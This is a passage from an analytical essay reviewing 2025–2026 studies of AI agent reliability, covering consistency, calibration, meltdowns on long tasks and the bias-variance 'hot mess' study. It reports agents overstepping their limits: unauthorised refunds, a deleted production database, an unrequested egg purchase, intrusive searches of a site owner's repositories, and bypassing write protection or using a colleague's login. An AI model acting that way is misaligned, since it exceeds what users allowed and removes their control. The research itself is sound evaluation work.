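Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA almost doubled, while consistency and predictability scores each rose by only 0.02. Most of the gain in overall reliability on GAIA came from handling tool faults better. Progress on τ-bench has been steadier. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that its structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, whereas GAIA's open web searches give models more ways to go wrong.

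The overall gain in reliability looks smaller on some measures than on others. Averaged over both benchmarks, reliability rises from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.87 for the top-ranked agent, which looks modest next to a rise in accuracy from 16.7% to 74.6%. But no agent scored below 0.69, so the lower two thirds of the reliability scale went unused. The distance from a perfect score fell by 58% for reliability and 70% for accuracy, so on this comparison reliability still lags, but by much less.

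Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs vary more.

Another explanation is the formula, which gives a score of 1 to a model that fails a task every time and 0 to a model that succeeds half the time, although most users would prefer the second. A weak model therefore scores 1 on every task that is far beyond its ability. For example, in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash was perfectly consistent on one type of task because it failed all 18 of them on all three attempts.

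Accuracy sets a minimum for the consistency score. For a model with overall accuracy a, the minimum is (2a − 1)², the score it would get if its chance of success were the same on every task. On GAIA this minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku but only 0.07 for GPT-5.5. To adjust for this, we can divide each score's distance above its minimum by the distance from the minimum to 1. The result is the share of the variation in outcomes that depends on which task the agent attempts rather than on luck. It is 0.64 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.57 for GPT-5.5, so the older model's large lead becomes a small one. GAIA's most accurate agent, which succeeds 79.2% of the time, has an adjusted score of 0.76, higher than both.

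Some of the extra variation in newer models may also come from the experiment's settings. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so those models ran with their developers' defaults.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports much better results for consistency. The study ran OpenAI's Luna model and its stronger Sol model as agents, giving each three attempts per case to diagnose the cause of a software failure. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% for Luna to 7–8% for Sol.

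Higher accuracy alone would have reduced the share of cases with mixed results, but by less than it actually fell. With the coding agent Codex, Luna solved about 69% of cases per attempt and Sol about 87%. If every case had been equally hard, about 64% of Luna's cases and 34% of Sol's would have had mixed results. Luna's actual share was about half of its expected figure and Sol's was less than a quarter, so Sol was more consistent than its higher accuracy alone would explain. This is one pair of models on one kind of task, but it shows that a capability gain can consist mostly of a gain in reliability.

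Measured robustness also depends on the choice of test. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled tool faults well, but some lost accuracy when a user rephrased a request, especially on GAIA. However, their fault test was mild. In the code they describe, the test system retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of all calls end in a permanent failure.

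*Claw-Eval* (2026) used a harsher test, in which up to 60% of calls hit an error or a delay. Models still usually completed a task in at least one of three attempts, but much less often in all three. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models tested, the gap between the two rates grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a higher score than GLM-5-Turbo but lost nearly twice as much. This supports the claim that reliability is partly separate from capability, because starting scores didn't predict which model would lose less.

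### Calibration improved, with help from accuracy

Calibration is one of the clearest improvements that Rabanser and colleagues found. On τ-bench, the score rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. These scores alone don't show that newer models express less confidence in their work.

That conclusion is probably wrong for these three models on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues found that every agent was severely overconfident on this benchmark, so a model's average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. That sum is about 88% for both Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, and about 91% for GPT-5.5. Confidence stayed about the same across the models, while accuracy rose closer to it.

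The Brier score has the same weakness when used to measure progress. An agent that always claims 90% confidence would score 0.35 if it succeeded 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeded 80% of the time, even though it had become no better at predicting which tasks it would fail.

On GAIA, GPT-5.2 was much less overconfident than Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku's average confidence was about 75%, but it answered only 13% of questions correctly. GPT-5.2 answered 33% correctly, with an average confidence of at most 52%.

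Discrimination is more useful to someone deciding which pieces of work to check, but it doesn't automatically improve as accuracy rises. On τ-bench it was 0.41 (worse than guessing) for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA the same models scored 0.73, 0.80 and 0.76. Rabanser and colleagues found more generally that discrimination improved in newer models on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA.

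Neither measure shows whether an agent would stop before making an irreversible mistake, because the agents rated their confidence only after they had finished. A low rating could prompt a person to review the work, but too late to prevent an unauthorised refund.

### Rule violations became rarer, but not clearly milder

τ-bench provides nearly all the evidence on harm, since agents almost never broke a rule on GAIA. The judge, GPT-4o, checked whether the agents changed bookings without authority, handled money correctly, verified customers' identities, protected personal data and resisted pressure to bend the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

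| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which it broke a rule | 64.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Average severity of the violation | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Expected harm per run | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Expected harm per run fell by more than 90% from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, almost entirely because the newer models committed violations less often. The average severity of violations fell only slightly, and the evidence for that decline is weak. The published percentages are consistent with 78 runs per model, three for each task, which would mean 50 runs with violations for Claude 3 Haiku, four for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. If one of GPT-5.5's five runs were rated high instead of medium, its average severity would rise from 0.60 to 0.70, erasing the difference.

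The averages do show that newer models produce far fewer high-severity violations on the same requests. An average of 0.70 requires a high-severity violation in at least 40% of the violating runs, because the others count for 0.5 or less. That means at least 20 such runs for Claude 3 Haiku. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 each had one or two. But when a run does break a rule, the chance that the violation is high-severity may not have changed much.

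Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. The severity score uses only the worst violation in each run, so this could be true of individual violations, but the average violating run was worse than medium for all three models. In an earlier edition of the results, Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, average severity ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across 11 agents, with no clear link to accuracy. An agent with 83.1% accuracy averaged 0.50, one with 80.8% averaged 0.75 and one with 50.0% averaged 0.57.

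So on identical tasks, the results support the claim that harmful failures become rarer as models become more capable, but offer little evidence that they become milder. The evidence comes from 26 airline tasks and a judge that can make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that such tests would have warned of incidents like the 2025 deletion of a production database (covered in a later section), but they are arguing from hindsight and did not test the agent involved.

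### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Two models with equal accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. This difference would disappear at perfect accuracy, because a model that succeeded at every task would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim 100% confidence. Critics could therefore argue that reliability will come with accuracy and needs no separate attention. Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for perfect accuracy but consider it practically irrelevant, since current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve.

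In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unreliability would stop mattering for high-stakes, unsupervised work only at an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

Princeton's own data give the objection some support. Across the 15 agents on its dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. The three agents with accuracies between 79% and 80% all have reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.86. Much of this link comes from predictability, which rises with accuracy even if the agent's confidence never changes. The correlation between accuracy and overall consistency is only about 0.54. The case for treating reliability as a separate property is therefore stronger for consistency than for the combined score.

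The objection also starts to apply to consistency well before accuracy is perfect. The formula for the minimum score gives an outcome consistency of at least 0.64 for a model with 90% accuracy and at least 0.96 for one with 99%. A very accurate agent therefore can't be very inconsistent on average, although its users may still be unable to tell which run in a hundred will fail.

The objection fails for harm even at perfect accuracy, because a successful run can still break a rule. When an agent changes a booking without checking the caller's identity, the run counts as a success if the caller is the real customer, but an impostor could exploit the same shortcut. Accuracy also doesn't limit how severe a failure can be, since an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs could destroy a database in that one run.

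Rabanser and colleagues also concede that slower progress may still be fast. If the linear trend in their first results continued, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% reliability will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. On that assumption, unreliability would shrink by about the same proportion each year, so if it fell from 0.31 to 0.13 in about two years, it would take roughly six more years to reach 0.01.

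### Tests that last minutes

Neither benchmark contains tasks that take many hours. Rabanser and colleagues stopped agents after ten minutes on GAIA tasks and after five minutes on τ-bench tasks. They list reliability over sessions lasting hours or days as an open research question, because small errors in an agent's notes or files could build up.

GAIA's three difficulty levels give a weak hint of how reliability changes with task length, since the easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. On harder questions, agents' costs became less predictable, and their calibration and discrimination got slightly worse. Outcome consistency rose for some models and fell for others, partly because a model that fails every hard question counts as consistent. Robustness to tool faults and changed data formats hardly varied with difficulty. These results don't show whether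 the gap between capability and reliability widens over a working day. Testing that requires experiments that vary task length, which the next section covers.

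## The case that stronger agents fail worse because they attempt more

Suppose a company asks two agents to move its customer records to a new database. The weaker agent copies the tables it understands, which hold 40% of the records, and stops. The stronger agent also tries to redesign the tables as it goes. Four times out of five this works and every record arrives, but the fifth time it breaks down halfway and leaves nothing usable. On average the stronger agent moves 80% of the records, twice as many as the weaker one, but its failures are worse because the weaker agent always delivers something.

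A model can do better on average and still fail worse if its capability leads it to choose more ambitious plans and those plans leave less usable work when they fail. People may also give stronger agents bigger jobs, which a later section discusses. To test the effect of ambition alone, researchers have to give every model the same tasks, make the tasks long enough to allow a choice of plan, and record what happens during each run. Khanal, Tao and Zhou attempted this in *Beyond pass@1*, published in March 2026.

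### Ten models on longer and longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested ten models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, sorted into four groups by how long they would take a person. For example, a short software task is to fix a single indexing error, and a long one is to add login and access tokens to a web application. The longest group contains tasks of two hours or more. The models were all open-weight (their trained parameters are published) and ranged from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5 with a trillion. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two set-ups, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The second set-up added a notepad, which helped no model on the longer tasks and hurt several, apparently because keeping notes used up steps.

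Mean success fell from 76.3% on the short tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed subtasks, and by this measure the software engineering score fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while the document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

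Other researchers have found the same decline, including in closed models. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine models follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one link at a time. Seven always reached the end of a two-link chain, but no model succeeded in more than a third of its runs on a 16-link chain. Three of the nine were closed models, all small and fairly old: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The results confirm that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but they are not evidence about ambition, which Mittal did not measure.

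Khanal and colleagues tried to detect ambition through "meltdowns", their term for runs in which an agent's behaviour becomes disorganised. The table shows their results for the set-up without a notepad.

| Model | Success, short tasks | Success, longest tasks | Partial credit, longest tasks | Meltdown rate, longest tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 95% | 83% | 0.89 | 13% |
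| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 82% | 0.87 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 81% | 0.84 | 4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 91% | 69% | 0.73 | 0% |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 61% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 0.62 | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 52% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77% | 31% | 0.38 | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 49% | 12% | 0.23 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 6% | 0.07 | 0% |

The two models with the most partial credit on the longest tasks also had the most meltdowns. Khanal and colleagues argue that this is because strong models try aggressive strategies with many steps, which usually work but sometimes lead to dead ends. Weak models, they say, follow shallow routines that never get far enough to melt down. The researchers therefore suggest saving an agent's progress when it melts down and restarting it with a fresh context, but they leave testing this to future work.

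The pattern rests on two of the ten models. Kimi K2.5 succeeded about as often as DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks but had roughly a fifth as many meltdowns. The top four models all succeeded on 91% to 95% of short tasks, but their meltdown rates on the longest tasks ranged from 0% to 19%. At most, high capability makes meltdowns possible, and other factors determine whether they happen.

### What the meltdown measure detects

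Whether these runs were meltdowns at all depends on the measure, which looks at the variety of tools in five consecutive calls. It calculates their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. Entropy is zero if the agent used a single tool and highest if it used five different ones. The measure flags a run when H exceeds 1.711 bits.

| Different tools in five calls | Most even split | Highest possible entropy (bits) |
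| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 |

An agent crosses the threshold only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls. The agents had seven basic tools, including ones for listing a folder, reading a file, writing a file and running a command. A competent programmer might use those four in that order and then read the file again to check it. That sequence has an entropy of 1.92 bits, so it would count as a meltdown.

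An agent that keeps repeating the same failing command has zero entropy and never triggers the flag. This is a problem for the explanation, because Khanal and colleagues describe spiralling partly as calling one tool repeatedly with small changes to its arguments. Their test program also cut off any run in which an agent made an identical call three times within six steps. A weak model stuck this way could therefore have a meltdown rate of zero.

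Tools designed to catch agents in trouble check for repetition instead. *ToolPulse*, the monitoring system in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), detects identical consecutive calls, cycles of similar actions, and repeated failures with the same error and no real attempt at recovery. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) does recommend tracking tool entropy, but notes that a high value can mean either that the agent is exploring broadly or that it can't choose the right tool.

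Khanal and colleagues could have settled whether the flagged runs were real meltdowns by reading some of them. They describe a procedure for labelling 50 runs by hand and choosing the threshold that best matches the labels. But they set the threshold automatically from 1,590 runs on short tasks, and left the comparison with hand-labelled meltdowns and real failures to future work. DeepSeek V3 failed in 18% of its runs on the longest tasks, and the measure flagged 19% of those runs. Either nearly all of its failures were meltdowns or a fair number of the flagged runs succeeded.

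Longer runs also have more chances to trigger the flag. If each window of five consecutive calls had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a run of 10 calls would have a 6% chance of a flag and a run of 40 calls a 30% chance. On the longest tasks, half of DeepSeek V3's flags came at step 17 or later, and half of MiniMax M2.5's at step 24 or later. An agent that gave up at step 10 would have stopped before most of those chances arose. GLM-4.5 Air, which had no meltdowns on these tasks, ended a quarter of its runs before completing the first subtask.

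If ambition grew with task length, meltdown rates should too. DeepSeek V3's rate rose from 4% on short tasks to 10% on medium ones, then fell to 5% on long ones before rising to 19% on the longest. MiniMax M2.5's rate also dipped on long tasks. The mix of tools each group of tasks requires might produce this pattern without any change in ambition. The meltdown rates are probably best read as a measure of how varied an agent's work is, which may be related to ambition but is a poor sign of collapse.

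### How much the failed runs left undone

The partial-credit scores allow a more direct test of whether these models fail worse. If a successful run scores 1, the average score of the failed runs is

(partial credit − success rate) / (1 − success rate)

On the longest tasks, this comes to about 0.35 for MiniMax M2.5, 0.28 for DeepSeek V3, 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.23 for Mistral 24B, 0.17 for Qwen3 32B, and 0.16 for Kimi K2.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, it is only 0.01.

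The two models with the most meltdowns thus completed more of the task when they failed than the others did. This is the opposite of the database example, in which the ambitious agent's failures left nothing. It is more striking because strong models mostly fail on tasks that are hard for all models. The figures are rough, since the published scores have only two decimal places and each of the two models failed in only about 50 of these runs. The averages also combine flagged and unflagged failures, so the flagged ones could still be worse. But the averages don't support the idea that ambitious models leave more work undone.

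Khanal and colleagues ran each agent in a temporary copy of its workspace and scored only what it completed, so the study did not measure any damage the agent caused, including harm outside the task.

### Variance and rankings

*Beyond pass@1* reports two other findings that seem to set stronger models apart. The first is that the variance amplification factor was about 2.4 to 2.6 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the other six. This factor is the variance of a model's results on the two longer groups of tasks divided by the variance on the two shorter groups. Khanal and colleagues interpret high amplification as a sign of capability rather than evidence that strong models become erratic on long tasks, because a model that nearly always fails has little variance to amplify.

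But the factor adds almost no information to the success rates. If a result is either success or failure, with probability p of success, its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at either extreme. The last column of the table applies this formula to Khanal and colleagues' published success rates.

| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from p(1 − p) |
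| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
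| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The strong models have high amplification factors because their success fell from near 95% towards 80%, which is closer to 50%. Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B have low factors because their success fell further below 50%. A model that succeeded 94% of the time at every length would have a factor of 1. *Beyond pass@1* recommends preferring models with both high long-task success and high amplification, but this advice is hard to accept because it would count against that model for not getting worse on longer tasks.

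The second finding is that models' rankings change with task length, so that success on short tasks is a poor guide to success on long ones, but the rankings mostly agree. In the success rates behind the 76.3% and 52.1% averages, the rank correlation between the shortest and longest tasks is about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Khanal and colleagues describe GLM-4.5 Air as falling from first on short tasks to fourth on the longest, and Llama 3.3 70B as recovering from fifth to third or fourth. The success rates don't show that recovery, since they put Llama 3.3 70B seventh on the short tasks and sixth on the longest.

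GLM-4.5 Air's first place is also doubtful. It led the next two models by one percentage point, with a margin of error of about four points. The study also contains a second set of success rates, used in the first table above, which seems to average all three attempts at each task instead of counting one result per task, as the first set does. In the second set, GLM-4.5 Air ranks fourth on both the short and the longest tasks, and the rank correlation rises to about 0.92.

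Some of the differences are real, however. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B had similar success rates on short tasks (75.8% and 74.7% in the first set), but on the longest tasks Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen 34.3%. Testing on long tasks can therefore help someone choose between two closely matched models, though short tasks are mostly enough for choosing between a strong model and a weak one.

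### Other studies of how agents fail

Khanal and colleagues tested no closed models but expected the leading ones to be more reliable. In *NetAgentBench*, Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026) also looked for meltdowns, testing four agents that configured computer networks over many turns. The agents could solve basic tasks but had severe meltdowns on expert-level ones.

The two studies define "meltdown" differently, however. Twabi and colleagues count an agent as melting down when it keeps repeating commands that don't work, which the entropy measure would miss. Their finding also links meltdowns to harder tasks, not to stronger models. Hard tasks may keep agents working longer, which gives them more time both to vary their tools and to repeat themselves. To tell whether agents melt down because they attempt more or because they run longer, researchers would need to compare meltdowns per step or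 look only at runs of equal length.

*NetAgentBench* also describes a failure called coherence collapse, in which an agent destroys a configuration that was already partly correct. This fits the ambition view better. The benchmark's completeness score is the share of requirements that the final network meets, so an agent that undid its own correct work would lose credit for it. Comparing each agent's best configuration with its final one would show whether stronger agents undo more of their correct work.

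Strong closed models do sometimes fail severely. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 made ten attempts at a data-collection task that had several kinds of fault. It scored a perfect 1 six times, 0.81 three times, and zero once. The zero, which can't be seen in the average of 0.84, is much like the stronger agent's fifth attempt at the database. But a total failure in one run out of ten could have many causes, and there is no evidence that an ambitious plan caused this one.

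Studies that classify failures offer other explanations. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs by models including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, and found that planning errors and memory lapses made up a larger share of failures as tasks became longer. Planning errors include over-ambitious plans, but also plans that leave out a step. An agent that forgets what it has done may also look disorganised, even if its plan was modest.

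*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) classified how agents failed after tools returned errors. In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools intensively without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. Excessive persistence was therefore the more common problem, as we would expect if stronger agents fail worse because they attempt more. But this problem doesn't seem limited to strong agents. It was especially common in GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, neither of them among the strongest by 2026, while the newer Kimi K2.6 more often explored too little.

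### Agents that do more than was asked

Agents that go beyond their instructions are a more direct sign of ambition. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Users seem to encounter this kind of overreach much more often than excessive caution. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, counted 498 cases of agents acting outside the scope of the task (7.5% of the total) and 276 of agents taking consequential steps without asking, but only 81 of agents asking for permission unnecessarily. These are counts of failures, so they can't show whether stronger models overreach more often.

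Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) set out to test that in *Agent Meltdowns*. They use "meltdown" in a third sense, to mean unsafe behaviour in response to a harmless error such as a missing file. In one trial, they asked an agent based on GPT-5.2 to open a page that did not exist. It guessed variants of the address, searched web archives, found the site owner's code repositories and read every text file in them. A weaker agent might well have reported the missing page and stopped.

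Of 2,000 runs with simulated errors, 64.9% contained at least one such behaviour of medium or high severity. Agents that explored more after an error were also more likely to behave unsafely, which closely fits the idea that agents fail worse when they attempt more. Jha and colleagues believe that more capable models are more creative in getting around obstacles and also less safe. They included models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 to test whether risk rises with capability, but their main finding, that meltdowns occurred with every model, doesn't establish that it does.

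The software around the model strongly affected how often it searched the web intrusively. When GPT-5 encountered a missing web page, it did so in 83 of 120 runs with one agent program, 49 with another, 18 with a third and none with a fourth. All four programs used the same model, so its capability can't explain the gap.

Two other studies found no simple link between overreach and capability. In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents worked on 30 security exercises in which they could reach the goal only by crossing a stated boundary. The estimated share of runs with a violation ranged from 13% to 66% across models, and models with nearly identical capability scores had significantly different rates. These rates measure what agents do when obeying means failing, a situation that is probably rarer in ordinary work.

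Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off real coding sessions partway and had three recent models continue them for up to three exchanges with a simulated user. A judge model rated how far each agent exceeded its mandate and how serious the consequences were. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, Kimi K3 averaged 1.53, DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.50 and GPT-5.6 Terra 1.38, and about seven in ten continuations got the lowest score. The agents' behavior varied more by situation than by model. They tried to get around a write-protected file in 87% to 94% of cases but used a colleague's login in only 1% to 6%.

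Kimi K3 edited files in 31% of sessions where the user had only asked questions, about twice as often as the next model, although some of these edits only touched comments or documentation. When the project's instructions explicitly banned changes to protected files, the other two models stopped bypassing the protection, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 out of 100 cases. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had reported excessive proactiveness and speculated that training on long tasks was the cause. If so, the training that makes agents better at long tasks could also make them attempt more than they should. Lim and Neo's results are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it by comparing versions of the model with and without such training.

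*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how far overreach depends on the model. The study ran the same three models in four coding products on 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, in which an agent could easily do more than the user wanted. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs, compared with 11.8% for MiniMax M2.7 and 12.8% for GLM-4.6. In Codex CLI, Sonnet overstepped least, in 5.4% of runs, and GLM most, in 13.5%. Sonnet went from overstepping most to overstepping least when only the product changed, which is evidence against a fixed link between capability and overreach.

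In OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, Sonnet overstepped in only 1.1% of runs, not counting those that timed out. Qu and colleagues conclude that the product's policy on permissions matters more than the model's competence. Asking first did not obviously reduce how much work got done, since agents completed 74.8% of their tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code. The tasks were short, though, so an agent that has to ask might still get less done over a whole working day.

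## The case that failures on hard tasks grow more random

Even with the same model, product and instructions, an agent may finish a task in one run and wreck it in the next. Some researchers expect this variation to cause many of the failures on hard tasks, so that failures will look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a strong form of this view in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggesting that an agent's behaviour tends to be less coherent the more intelligent it is.

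Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They found that errors become more random as models reason for longer, but that this randomness has no consistent link with model size. They measured how much a model's errors vary between attempts at the same task, not how much harm the errors do.

### Bias and variance

Suppose someone asks a model the same question 30 times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, all of its error is bias. If its answers are right on average but scattered around that average, all of its error is variance. For squared errors, the two parts add up exactly:

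error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the right answer to the model's average answer. Variance is the average squared distance from that average to the individual answers. Hägele and colleagues use the term error-incoherence for the share of error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance over all questions / total error over all questions

A value of 0 means the model repeats its errors exactly, and a value of 1 means none of its error is systematic.

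Error-incoherence can rise while random errors become rarer, as in this hypothetical comparison:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total error | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 80% |
| Random error (variance) | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Systematic error (bias²) | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The stronger model has 73% less random error and 93% less systematic error than the weaker one, so random error makes up a larger share of its total error.

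If a model passes a pass-or-fail test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that an earlier attempt failed, so a high value is good when the model can try again.

### Thirty attempts at each question

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. They found this was enough for stable averages over a set of questions, though not necessarily for a single question.

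Two of the tests were multiple-choice: GPQA, which has hard science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Each model saw a question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt and answered it three times with each set. The closed models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) gave a probability for every answer option, so they could express doubt. The main score was cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. It splits in a similar way:

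average cross-entropy = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here f is the set of probabilities from one attempt, f̄ is the geometric average over all attempts, and y gives the right answer a probability of 1. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. The results looked similar under squared error.

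To test agents, Hägele and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in software projects. Each model attempted every task 30 times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per attempt. The researchers scored each of a task's automated tests separately, so the pass-or-fail interpretation applies directly.

Hägele and colleagues also asked models safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their objectives. In one version, the model chose between answers, one of which was safe. In another, it answered freely, and the researchers converted its answers into vectors representing their meaning and measured how widely the vectors spread. The answers show only what a model claims it would do.

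### Longer runs, more random errors

The best-supported result is that errors were more random where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of a model's attempts, then compared equal groups of them. Error-incoherence rose with length on GPQA and SWE-bench for every model they tested. It also rose on the safety questions with fixed answers, but this evidence is weaker because they left out question sets with no noticeable trend.

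More mistakes don't necessarily mean a larger share of variance, because a mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias. This answers a reader's objection that the study's result is trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. On SWE-bench, tasks that took more actions generally had more test failures, but each failure was more likely to disappear on another attempt.

Length could still just reflect difficulty, since models tend to reason longer about harder questions. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split each question's attempts at their median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones but about the same accuracy.

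However, the longer attempts may differ for a reason that has little to do with the model. A short argument may lead plausibly to only two of a question's four answers, while longer arguments can lead to any of them. Suppose short and long attempts are both right 60% of the time. If all the wrong short attempts choose the same answer, their error-incoherence is 60% under squared error. If the wrong long attempts are spread evenly over the other three answers, it is 73%. Any model that answered such a question would show the same pattern. This objection is weaker for SWE-bench, where a test can only pass or fail, though longer runs may also change more of a program and so affect more tests.

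Long reasoning doesn't seem to cause random errors by itself. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget through the developers' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An attempt that runs unusually long for its question may instead be a sign that the model is struggling. People who supervise agents could treat such attempts as a warning, since run length is easy to monitor.

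No attempt on SWE-bench could last more than an hour, so extending the trend to tasks that keep an agent working all day would be a guess. If the trend does continue, failures on those tasks should vary even more from one attempt to the next.

### Mixed results for model size

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy MMLU questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, because variance fell more slowly than bias as models grew. Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy.

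Results for other model families were similar, with exceptions. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size for Gemma3 but not for Meta's Llama3. In a regression on the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

Error-incoherence on hard questions rises partly because models improve. A model that passes every test half the time has an error-incoherence of 50%, and one that passes every test 95% of the time has an error-incoherence of 95%. The second model is better on every test, but its error-incoherence is higher because its failures are on tests it usually passes. Error-incoherence may fall on easy questions because a large model has few errors left except those it makes every time. Some of these may come from wrong answer keys, which Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity contained no mistakes.

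Randomness rose more clearly with size in an artificial experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

which describes a four-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They learned from 20,000 paths of the real optimiser and then had to follow their own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

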